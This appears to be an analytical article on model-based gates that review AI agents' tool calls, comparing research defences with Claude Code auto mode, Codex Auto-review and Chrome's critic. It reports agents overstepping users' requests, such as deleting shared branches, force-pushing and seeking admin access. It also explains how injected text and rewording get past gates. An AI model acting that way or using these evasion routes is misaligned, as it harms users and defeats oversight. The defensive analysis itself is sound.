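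AttriGuard allows a call if the second run produces the same one, and blocks it if the second run never calls that tool. If the second run calls the same tool with different arguments, a judge model decides from the user's task and the competing calls. The judge receives neither the tool results nor the agent's reasoning, although an argument can contain an attacker's text. The rewriting model, however, reads the raw text.

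He and colleagues report that, across four agent models and four fixed attacks, the attack success rate was 0%, completed tasks fell by about 3%, and token use roughly doubled.

ActGuard combines a causal test with a detector. At each step, the agent predicts one to three tools it may need next. If the next call uses a different tool, ActGuard splits the earlier tool results into short chunks, picks the five most closely related to the call and hides each in turn. A small local model calculates how much hiding each chunk reduces the unexpected tool's advantage over the expected one. If the tool was expected, ActGuard looks for the chunks that supplied the call's arguments.

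A verifier model receives the suspect chunks along with the user's request, the proposed call and the earlier tool results, so it reads a lot of untrusted text. It decides which chunks are injections, the program hides those, and the agent proposes an action again.

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks, some of which include legitimate instructions from third parties. With GPT-5-mini as the verifier, the attack success rate fell from 51.1% to 2.1%, and the share of user tasks completed under attack rose from 35.4% to 47.5%. In one of the benchmark's three settings, removing the step that traces arguments raised the attack success rate from 3.0% to 24.5%. Checking only the choice of tool is evidently not enough, because an attacker can change the tool's arguments instead.

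### Four cases at the joinery firm

The timber payment is one of four cases that separate these questions. In an easier case, the agent is paying invoices when a stranger's email leads it to propose sending the payroll file to an outside address.

The third case involves no attacker. The office manager writes only "get us straight with the timber supplier", and the supplier's genuine statement adds a late charge of 180 euros to the 4,800 owed. The agent proposes to pay 4,980 euros.

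The fourth is the architect's email, which contains requests for a quote and the firm's customer list. The manager told the agent to act on this email.

| Proposed action | Text question | Task question | Authorisation question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail the payroll file to a stranger | Caught if the detector recognises the wording | Caught | Caught |
| Pay the timber supplier at the stranger's account | Caught if the detector recognises the wording | Missed | Caught if the judge can check the account number |
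| Pay the late charge | Nothing to find | Approved | Unclear without asking the manager |
| Send the architect the quote | May be blocked by mistake | Approved | Approved |
| Send the architect the customer list | May be caught | May be approved | Not clearly authorised |

Gates handle attacks like the payroll email best. A plan for paying invoices would not include sending files to strangers, and AlignmentCheck's instructions cover the case almost word for word. Weng and colleagues complain that existing benchmarks rely on attacks like this, which are unrelated to the agent's task, and that this makes defences look stronger.

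Gong and Deng concede that, given a request like "Pay the bill in the email", PlanGuard can confirm that a payment is called for but has nothing to check the account number against. AlignmentCheck has the same gap, and its instructions would lead it to approve the timber payment. ARGUS would trace the account number to the stranger's email and should refuse the payment, provided it has labelled that passage anomalous. It can do this more reliably if the agent has already read the supplier's entry in the firm's records.

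The tests of cause are less certain here than their scores suggest. AttriGuard's rewriting preserves facts, so the rewritten email would still contain the new account number, and the agent could well pay the same account on the second run. ActGuard would find the email that supplied the number and pass it to the verifier, which looks for injected instructions. If the stranger had sent a convincing invoice with the wrong bank details and no instructions, the verifier might find nothing to remove.

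No attacker is behind the late charge, so a detector would find no injection and a test of cause would find no attacker's influence. AlignmentCheck would presumably approve the payment, because the manager asked the agent to pay the supplier. ARGUS might approve it too, because it keeps unspecified details open until the agent finds evidence, and the supplier's own statement is good evidence for 4,980 euros. But the manager may be disputing the charge, so somebody should ask her. These designs can approve the action, block it or remove some of the text, but none has a verdict that means "ask the user".

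The architect's email consists of instructions, so a detector that ignores the manager's request would correctly find some but would be wrong to block them. PromptArmor might delete the request for the quote, although Shi and colleagues note that a guard model can use the user's task as context. AlignmentCheck never receives the email, so it can't confirm that the architect asked for a quote, and the rule to approve when in doubt would make it more likely to approve sending both the quote and the customer list. With ARGUS, whether the list is sent depends on how a model labels one line of the email and on three constraints drawn from the manager's request of half a dozen words.

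AttriGuard leaves the extreme form of this case out of scope. The paper excludes 62 of 944 attack cases from its version of AgentDojo, either because the attack involved no tool call or because the user had handed the decision entirely to text that an attacker could change. It gives the example of a user who tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file. An attacker who can edit the file can add an item to the list.

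## Model gates in use and how they compare with human approval

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that read and edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. Both originally asked the user to approve most steps that could do damage. During 2026 the two companies built action judges that answer these requests in the user's place. Google has added a related check to Chrome's browsing agent. Because these gates run in products, their developers could test them on real work, and Anthropic also compared its gate with people.

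### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic attributes these high rates to approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many similar prompts click "approve" without reading.

Most of the commands a coding agent proposes are harmless, so someone who read every prompt would still approve most of them. The high approval rate alone therefore doesn't show that users aren't reading the prompts. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of single requests. However, people have more reasons to reject a plan, such as preferring another design.

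By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem at OpenAI, where a sizeable minority of users in the company's internal traffic had allowed every command beginning with "python". An agent can write almost any program in Python, so a rule like that allows almost anything.

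Some evidence comes from outside the two companies. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval was on in 80 of those cases, and the prompt told the user too little in 31, with a few reports counted in both groups. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains, so reading the prompt more closely wouldn't help. Because all 290 reports describe failures, they can't show how often approval prevents harm.

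Users who turn off approval prompts may still supervise the agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users enabled automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. Some of them may have stopped checking each command and started watching the work as a whole.

### How auto mode reaches a verdict

Anthropic's auto mode replaces the user's click with a model gate. The company built it mainly for people who would otherwise turn the prompts off, and mainly to prevent accidents. Its internal incident log includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a program) from a shared server, and one that tried to alter the structure of a live database. No attacker was involved. Anthropic calls such actions overeager, meaning that the agent is trying to help but goes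 further than the user would approve. It tuned the gate to catch these and honest mistakes, and expects the gate to stop injected actions as well, because a refusal blocks an action regardless of why the agent proposed it.

Not every tool call gets a review. The program sorts calls into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one covering all Python scripts, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the review.
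2. Edits to files inside the project directory also run without review. The programmer can inspect and undo them later with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
3. Everything else goes to a model that Anthropic calls the transcript classifier. This tier includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The first two tiers are a rule gate, and the classifier is an action judge. At launch, the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first stage, the model is instructed to block when in doubt and outputs a single token, yes or no. A call that passes runs immediately. If the call is flagged, the model receives the same input with a different final instruction, reasons step by step and decides whether the call runs. Most calls never reach this second stage, which can reuse most of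 the computation from the first.

Both stages follow the same written procedure. The classifier checks the call against more than twenty block rules, then a short list of exceptions, and then what the user asked for. It must judge a command by its effect, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier must assess what the script does.

Auto mode's classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. AlignmentCheck, Meta's action judge, has the opposite default and must approve when in doubt. Auto mode at least checks whether the user authorised an action, although its classifier has limited means of determining this.

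A separate detector, which Anthropic calls a probe, scans tool results before Claude receives them. If a web page or file appears to contain an injection, the probe adds a warning to treat the content as suspect and keep to the user's request. Unlike PromptArmor, which deletes suspicious words, the probe leaves them in place. A false alarm therefore does little harm, but Claude may follow an injection despite the warning.

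### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The program strips out the tool results and everything Claude wrote around its calls.

The classifier doesn't see Claude's own words because they might persuade it to make a bad decision. For example, an agent about to delete something could write that the user had implicitly approved it, or that the files were certainly its own. The classifier doesn't see tool results either, because injections arrive in them. Suppose a file tells the agent to send the project's passwords to an outside address, and the agent proposes to do so. The classifier can refuse without seeing the file, since the user never asked for passwords to be sent out.

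When Anthropic also gave the classifier Claude's messages and the tool results, the classifier became worse at catching overeager actions, perhaps because the longer record was harder to follow and contained the agent's own account of events. Given only the tool calls, the classifier had its lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

The drawback is that the classifier can't check where the details of an action came from. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. Anthropic accepts this drawback to keep injections out.

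A classifier given the same information would cause serious problems at the joinery firm. The manager's request named no account numbers, so the classifier would either refuse all six payments or approve all six.

After Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked the gate in a commissioned test, Anthropic gave the classifier more information from sources other than what the agent reads. This includes whether a repository (a project's shared store of code) is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. In the bookkeeping case, the equivalent would be the supplier's entry in the firm's own records.

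### Subagents and repeated refusals

Claude Code can start subagents that each take on part of a job. The main agent writes a subagent's instructions, which appear where the user's message would normally be. A classifier that looked only at the subagent's work would treat the instructions as the user's, so whatever the subagent did would look authorised.

The classifier checks each task when the main agent hands it to a subagent, and can refuse it. It checks again when the subagent finishes, because an injection in something the subagent read may have hijacked it while it was working. This second check covers all the subagent's actions but can only attach a warning to the results. Newer versions also review messages between agents, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

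When the classifier refuses a call, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode stops the agent and asks the user. If the agent is running unattended, the program ends the run.

### The March 2026 results

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 tool calls that its employees' agents had made. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data out (exfiltration).

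| | False blocks on real calls | Misses on real overeager actions | Misses on synthetic exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only calls the first has flagged, so it can release calls but never block new ones. It released about 95% of the harmless calls it reviewed. It also released about one in nine of the overeager ones, which raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%.

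At a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 200 calls like those in the test would have about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken refusal, if the errors were independent. This is why auto mode lets the agent continue after a refusal. Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, found a refusal in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the gate is useful, but the figure doesn't distinguish justified refusals from mistaken ones.

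The 17% figure is based on about nine missed actions in a sample of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample includes only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out any that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a model to catch.

None of the three sets tests the gate against a live attacker. The exfiltration attempts come closest, since injections often aim to steal data and many of the attempts used disguised commands. But Anthropic generated them in advance, and nobody revised them after a refusal.

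Anthropic says 17% is a large improvement over running with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every approval prompt carefully.

### Mistaking related consent for consent to the action

In most of the missed actions Anthropic examined, its classifier had identified the danger, such as a deletion or a command that would overwrite shared work. It then mistook something in the user's messages for permission and let the call through.

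In one example, the user had said "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed change to a shared program). The agent proposed a force-push, which replaces the history stored on the server and can destroy other people's work. The force-push concerned the same pull request, but the user had agreed only to tidying it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that single approval as standing permission.

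The bookkeeping agent's gate could make the same mistake without any attacker. Suppose the office manager approves a payment of 4,800 euros to the timber supplier, and a week later the agent proposes to pay the supplier for a second order, which hasn't arrived. The gate finds a recent approval for the same supplier and kind of action, but the manager only agreed to pay for the first order and would probably want to wait for the second to arrive before paying for it.

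The classifier's instructions require consent that covers the action's effect, but in these cases the model approved actions when the user's consent only concerned the same subject. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good. This is understandable, because people seldom spell out every step of a request, and a gate that required explicit consent to each step would refuse ordinary work.

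The classifier does sometimes catch actions that exceed the user's request. Anthropic describes a session in which someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the classifier caught Claude trying to assign a role with full administrative control.

Anthropic has since left the classifier less discretion over such judgements in the most harmful cases. Sending code or secrets to an outside party is now a "hard deny", which the classifier should refuse whatever the user has said. A user who wants it done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Other rules now specify how closely the user's consent must match the action. If a change to a project's automation would send secrets elsewhere when it runs, the user must have named that effect, and approval to save or upload the change isn't enough. These rules are still instructions to a model, so they make the error less likely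 but don't rule it out.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April 2026. Codex runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. By default, the agent can read most files but can write only within the project and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*. The agent must request approval to exceed these limits, for example to download a package. Auto-review sends that request to a second agent, which at launch ran on GPT-5.4.

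Trębacz and colleagues argue for separating the main agent from the reviewer that approves its actions. The main agent's training pushes it to finish the task, so it may treat a refused permission as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a single action should run.

The reviewer gets a fuller record than auto mode's classifier. According to *Auto-review*, OpenAI's documentation for the product, the reviewer normally receives the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and the relevant tool calls and their results. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only lookups, though it rarely does.

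In the timber case, such a reviewer could discover that the account number came from a stranger's email, but it would also read whatever the stranger had written to influence it. Anthropic gave up its classifier's ability to trace where information came from in order to keep injected text away from it, while OpenAI kept that ability and accepted the exposure. Anthropic found that the extra material made its classifier worse on overeager actions, but this doesn't settle which choice is better against an attacker.

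When the reviewing model refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Codex interrupts the agent after three consecutive refusals, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in the same turn.

The user can also overrule a refusal by picking the refused action from a list. Codex then records an approval for one retry of that exact action. The retry still goes to the reviewer, which can refuse again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal. This is authorisation in the strict sense because the user consents to a particular action. The user gives that consent through Codex's own controls, so neither the agent nor an outsider has to report what the user agreed to.

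Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Without Auto-review, the user would have faced 720 prompts.

Trębacz and colleagues also published the following evaluation results:

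| Test | Result | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests that users had approved | 99.1% approved | 0.9% false blocks, if the users were right |
| Synthetic overeager actions | 90.3% refused | 9.7% misses |
| Synthetic injections: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% refused | 0.7% misses |
| All synthetic injection categories | 90.2% refused | 9.8% misses |

The first figure compares the reviewer's decisions with the user's own clicks. Trębacz and colleagues say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so some of the 0.9% may be correct refusals. The figure is also a weak test of whether the reviewer approves too much, since a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%.

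The two injection figures differ because the higher one leaves out categories such as destructive deletion and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues give the lower figure in a footnote. They say the reviewer let cases through mostly because it didn't consider them serious enough, and that they often agreed with it. If so, the test set labelled some fairly harmless actions as attacks. The lower figure is still better to quote for injections in general, because an attacker can choose any category.

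Auto-review's 9.7% miss rate for overeager actions can't be directly compared with auto mode's 17%. OpenAI used made-up cases, Anthropic used cases from real sessions, and the two gates review different sets of actions.

OpenAI's human and automated testers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI is fixing these cases but doesn't expect such a system ever to provide firm guarantees. Auto-review also never examines what the agent does inside the sandbox.

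### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The third product splits the work between a model and the user. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the User Alignment Critic, a separate model built on Google's Gemini that approves or vetoes each action of the browser's agent. The agent's main model reads web pages, and Parker accepts that this leaves it inherently vulnerable to indirect injection. The critic receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered page content. After a veto, the main model gets feedback and plans again, and it can hand control back to the user if it keeps failing.

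Google Cloud describes the critic as part of Chrome auto browse and claims that it vetoes a hijacked agent's action instantly. Parker makes the more careful claim that web content can't poison the critic directly, but gives no error rates. A critic that nobody can inject may still approve a harmful action that suits the user's goal.

The critic mainly addresses the task question, whether an action serves the user's stated goal. Chrome asks the user for authorisation. Before a purchase, payment or message, the agent should try to pause and get permission, or ask the user to do the last step. Chrome also asks before the agent opens certain banking or medical sites, which it identifies from a fixed list, and before the agent signs in with a saved password.

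Chrome has an "ask the user" verdict, which the research designs lack. If the joinery firm's agent worked this way, the critic would probably approve the timber payment and the manager would get a prompt. She could catch the wrong account number if the prompt showed it and she checked it against her records. Chrome asks only at a few important moments, so fatigue should be less of a problem than with a coding agent that asks dozens of times a day. But someone paying fifty invoices in an afternoon would still see fifty similar prompts.

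### People and auto mode on the same commands

Anthropic tested how often people approve dangerous commands. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study and had them work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Approving the prompt did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

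The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester had approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other numbers follow from these:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
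| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both the tester and the gate to approve each command would have stopped 943 of them, or 89.6%. Adding this kind of human review to auto mode would have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed the same. The testers' decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main reason for their low score, because more than four in five approved the command even when it came early. Some may have been clicking through from the start, out of habit or because nothing of their own was at risk, and others may not have recognised the danger.

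The study's most obvious weakness is that its testers had nothing to lose. Programmers might well read more carefully if their own work were about to disappear. But even at three times the testers' catch rate, they would catch about 41% of dangerous commands, less than half of auto mode's rate.

The choice of commands matters more for prompt injection. Anthropic planted clearly dangerous commands in place of whatever the agent had proposed, so many probably had little to do with the task. Action judges are good at catching such commands. The study included no case like the timber payment, where a person may know something the gate wasn't given, such as that the supplier always announces a change of bank by telephone. Anthropic also gives no false-block rate for the same sessions, so the 89% doesn't show how often the gate blocked legitimate commands. The company that sells the gate commissioned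 the study.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same title, accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run. He worries more about injection than about accidents, and wants more independent confirmation that auto mode protects against it than the evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. In his example, a software package's instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a second, malicious package that steals data before running the tests. The user wanted the tests run, and Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could detect the theft.

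Anthropic also compared the two kinds of approval in real work, which the tester study didn't cover. From May to June 2026, it took sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But Anthropic didn't assign users to modes at random, and people who choose manual approval may do so because their work is riskier. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't give the rate of harm in ordinary use.

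### Where the gates stand now

Codex users turn on Auto-review with a setting, and companies can replace part of its policy with their own. By late April, it accounted for most Codex desktop app use within OpenAI, measured in tokens. OpenAI has since listed it among the layers of protection for the persistent agents it runs itself, and released a new version around the start of August.

Auto mode has spread faster. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview for one plan, and according to a later note on the page, it became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. In the newest versions, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code start in auto mode by default on every plan. Users can still choose manual approval, and they can write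 rules that force an approval prompt for particular tools even in auto mode. A firm could use such a rule to require human approval for every payment.

Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. It also says auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. That suits a long programming job but would be a poor fit for an agent deciding whether to pay a disputed late charge.

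On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. Enterprise administrators will get an email before it becomes the default for their organisations. The company says its published figures are specific to Claude Code, so they don't measure how often the gate will be wrong in the other apps.

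## Why rewording can get an action past the gate

The stranger who wrote the timber email could have asked for the same payment in many other ways. Rewording a request means changing how it is expressed while keeping what it would bring about. The attacker needs only one version that the agent acts on and the gate approves. The argument that such a version may exist has four premises:

1. The gate reaches its verdict from text, or from the written form of an action.
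2. One purpose has many wordings, and the gate's verdict isn't the same for all of them.
3. Some of the wordings that the gate passes still move the agent to act.
4. The attacker can search among wordings while the defence stays fixed.

If all four premises hold, some wording may get through even though the gate caught nearly everything in a test. Any of the premises can be false for a particular system. For example, if a gate approves payments only to accounts on a fixed list, no rewording of the email will get it to approve a payment to the stranger's account.

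### Averages and worst cases

A miss rate is an average, whereas an attacker looks for the best case. For a wording w of one dangerous request, let a(w) be the probability that the agent proposes the action, and m(w) the probability that the gate then approves it. A tester who draws wordings from some collection and counts the successes is estimating

average success = E[ a(w) × m(w) ]

while the attacker wants the wording with the largest a(w) × m(w). If one wording in a thousand always works and the rest never do, the average is 0.1% and the maximum is 100%.

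A larger test can still miss wordings that get an action past the gate. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 wordings drawn at random from a collection of a million, and none succeeds. By a statistical rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the collection would succeed, which still allows for nearly 3,000 successful wordings. The test gives no bound for kinds of wording that the collection left out.

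Even if some wording would pass the gate, an attacker may need many tries to find it. If one wording in 300 works, an attacker who picks at random needs about 300 tries. If one in ten million works, the search could easily cost more than a payment of 4,800 euros. Feedback shortens the search, because the attacker can keep whatever brought an attempt closer to success. A beatable gate may therefore still protect the joinery firm from a stranger who will spend only an afternoon trying.

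### Hiding the outsider's text

A developer can keep untrusted text away from the gate, as with auto mode's classifier and Chrome's critic. A remark addressed to the gate then never reaches it, and rewording the email can affect the verdict only by changing what the agent proposes.

The gate still has to compare the written action with the user's request, so the attacker now needs an action that looks authorised. The timber payment is one such action, and a task that a hijacked agent gives to a subagent as if it came from the user can be another. Some of the outsider's words can also remain in the action, for instance in a payment reference or the body of an outgoing email.

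Hiding text has a cost that no improvement in the model can remove. Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, prove this for gates that receive only the proposed call. PolicyGuard itself is a model gate for customer-service agents. It checks whether the agent has followed company policy, for example by getting a customer's explicit "yes" before booking a flight. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy, given both. A gate that outputs a score between 0 and 1 from the call alone has an average squared error of at least

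E[ p(1 − p) ] + E[ Var(p | A) ]

The p(1 − p) part comes from the uncertainty that remains even with the full history, and the variance is the error added by leaving the history out. Suppose the same booking call occurs equally often with and without the customer's consent, and the conversation always shows whether the customer consented. The error could be zero with the conversation, but without it the best available score is 0.5 every time, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A gate that must answer yes or no without the conversation gives both calls the same verdict and gets one of them wrong.

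Kang and colleagues counted 43 requirements in the airline policy they used, 29 of which depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. When they removed the conversation from the gate's input but kept the model, the policy and the tool results, the success rate in tasks where the agent should have changed a booking fell from 26% to zero over 104 runs.

Auto mode's classifier does receive the user's messages, so it loses less information. But the same reasoning applies to anything it doesn't receive, such as where an account number came from.

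Restoring the conversation history also restores the untrusted claims in it. PolicyGuard reads the full conversation, and Kang and colleagues tested it with false claims that a supervisor had approved the action, that someone had verified the customer's identity, or (in a tool's output) that the action was pre-approved. Without these claims, the agent with PolicyGuard behaved correctly in all four attempts at each of 24 tasks where it should have refused. With them, it did so on 87.5% to 95.8% of the tasks, compared with 66.7% to 75% for an agent without the gate. The gate held up fairly well, but the test used only a few fixed claims, which nobody revised after a refusal.

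### The same content in different words

Some of the clearest evidence that verdicts vary with wording comes from guard models, classifiers that score a chatbot's replies as safe or unsafe. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) had a small language model rephrase replies and discard any versions whose meaning had changed, then scored the versions with six open guard models. At least one rephrasing changed the verdict to safe for 36% to 75% of the replies that a guard had confidently scored as unsafe, depending on the guard. Fewer than 1% of the replies confidently scored as safe flipped to unsafe.

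An attacker needs to flip the verdict from unsafe to safe, but the evidence for this flip is rough. Several of the percentages are exactly 50, 60 or 75, which suggests that few replies were in the unsafe group. The model that wrote the rephrasings also checked them, and it may have accepted some that softened the content. The guards were also judging offensive language, not payments.

Pinneri and Louizos then trained each guard to give all versions of a reply the same score. The average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard model, and from 35.0% to 6.5% for the smaller ShieldGemma model. One version of the training achieved consistency partly by pushing every score towards "safe", which in a gate could let more unsafe actions through. On styles absent from the training, such as legal language and pirate talk, the larger Llama Guard model flipped less often on unsafe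 replies (37%, down from 58%) but more often on safe ones (10%, up from 6.5%).

Rewording the judge's own instructions can also change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, gave four small commercial models records of agents' behaviour and a safety policy to apply. They then reworded the policy, for instance by moving its exceptions to the front, and three annotators confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. A model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt, so they subtracted the rate at which this happened. The rewordings still changed up to 9.1% of verdicts. With a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, verdicts changed no more often after rewording than when the prompt was identical.

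A miss rate measured with one wording of the gate's policy may not hold after a developer tidies up the text. Rewording the policy isn't an attack, because an outsider usually can't edit it.

### Judging effects instead of words

If verdicts depend too much on wording, the natural remedy is to judge what an action would do. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) tested how close existing gates come to this. Developers usually test gates on structured calls with named arguments, but coding agents often write their actions as a line of Python or a shell command. The study took recorded calls from AgentDojo and from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, and used a program to rewrite each call in the other forms. The program then parsed each result to confirm that it still named the same tool and arguments. The user's request and the history stayed the same.

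The table gives false-block rates on the AgentDojo calls. The first five gates are models that researchers trained or adapted to check agents, and the rest are general-purpose language models.

| Gate | False blocks on structured calls | Change when written as a shell command |
|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 points |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 points |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 points |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 points |
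| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 points |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +1.5 points |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +1.2 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.8 points |

Four of the five specialised gates blocked far more harmless actions when the same actions arrived as shell commands, but none of the five missed more of the dangerous ones. So the test confirms that form can change a verdict, but not that changing the form gets dangerous actions approved. Demirkiran and Ernstberger used one plain style for each form and didn't search for a style that would get past the gates. They can't explain why the fifth gate, StepGuard, stayed steady.

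The results for the general-purpose models support the objection. Gemini 3.8 Flash didn't change any of its verdicts on the AgentDojo calls, so a capable model can apparently recognize the same action when it is written in different syntax.

The agent's explanation of its action is another kind of wording, and removing it affected the approving models differently. Without it, the share of harmless AgentDojo calls that Claude Sonnet 5 blocked fell by 3.2 percentage points, because the explanations in AgentDojo repeated the injected instruction. The share of harmless calls that AgentDoG blocked rose by 11.9 points.

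For the unstable gates, Demirkiran and Ernstberger wrote a parser of about forty lines that turns the Python or shell version back into the structured call before the gate reads it. This removes the effect of the rewording entirely, because their changes are reversible. It wouldn't work for arbitrary code, because a program can download its instructions or build a command from a file's contents, so what it does can depend on things that aren't in its text.

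Even when an action's effect is clear, the gate must also determine whether the user agreed to it. Auto mode's classifier got this wrong in most of the misses that Anthropic examined. The effect of the timber payment, for example, is clear, but a gate can still approve it.

A series of actions can also be harmful when no single action in it is. Suppose the agent corrects a supplier's payment details in the firm's records, then uses them to pay an invoice some days later. Both actions are ordinary bookkeeping, and the payment matches the records. A gate that judges one call at a time could approve both, and so could a careful person who saw them a week apart.

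A longer series of actions gives the gate more chances to catch an attack, but only if at least one step looks wrong on its own. With five suspicious steps and an independent 50% chance of catching each, the gate would catch at least one about 97% of the time. Trębacz and colleagues similarly report that Auto-review would have refused at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in MonitoringBench, a benchmark of whole agent runs.

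### The attacker has to fool two models

A wording that passes the gate is useless to the attacker unless it also gets the agent to act. Anthropic relies on this when it argues that auto mode's two layers compound. An injection has to escape the detector that scans tool results, then steer Claude into a call that the classifier approves as safe and in line with what the user wants. A forceful command that may sway the agent is easy to detect, and softening it enough to escape the detector may leave it with no effect.

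Some wordings manage both, such as the polite "important message" template, which moved agents and often got past PromptGuard 2.

An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from the testing company Trajectory Labs tested the agent and the gate together. It ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each against several agents, using attacks optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic, 137 of 720 attacks (19.03%) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, and 42 of 720 (5.83%) succeeded with Auto-review switched on as the gate. In those 42 runs, the attack manipulated the agent and the gate didn't stop it, although the attack hadn't been optimised against either.

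No attack succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But the gate had almost nothing to stop, because the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% without it.

The attack success rate is the agent's compliance rate multiplied by the gate's miss rate, but the miss rate must be measured on calls that the attacked agent proposed. Suppose the agent complies in 20% of attempts, and the gate missed 5% of dangerous actions in its developer's test. If the attacked agent's calls are no harder to judge than the ones in the test, the attack succeeds in 0.20 × 0.05 = 1% of attempts. If the gate misses half of the attacked agent's calls, the attack succeeds in 0.20 × 0.50 = 10% of attempts, even though the gate's test result is the same.

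Such a gap is plausible because some features of an attack may work on both models. An injected request that fits the user's task and comes with a reasonable pretext is more likely to move the agent, and the resulting action also looks appropriate to the gate. In the Trajectory Labs figures, 137 attacks succeeded without the gate and 42 succeeded with it, or 31% as many. In OpenAI's own test on synthetic injections, Auto-review missed 9.8%. The 31% isn't an exact miss rate, since the two sets of runs were separate and Auto-review may not have examined every harmful step, but it suggests that OpenAI's test set was easier than the Trajectory Labs attacks.

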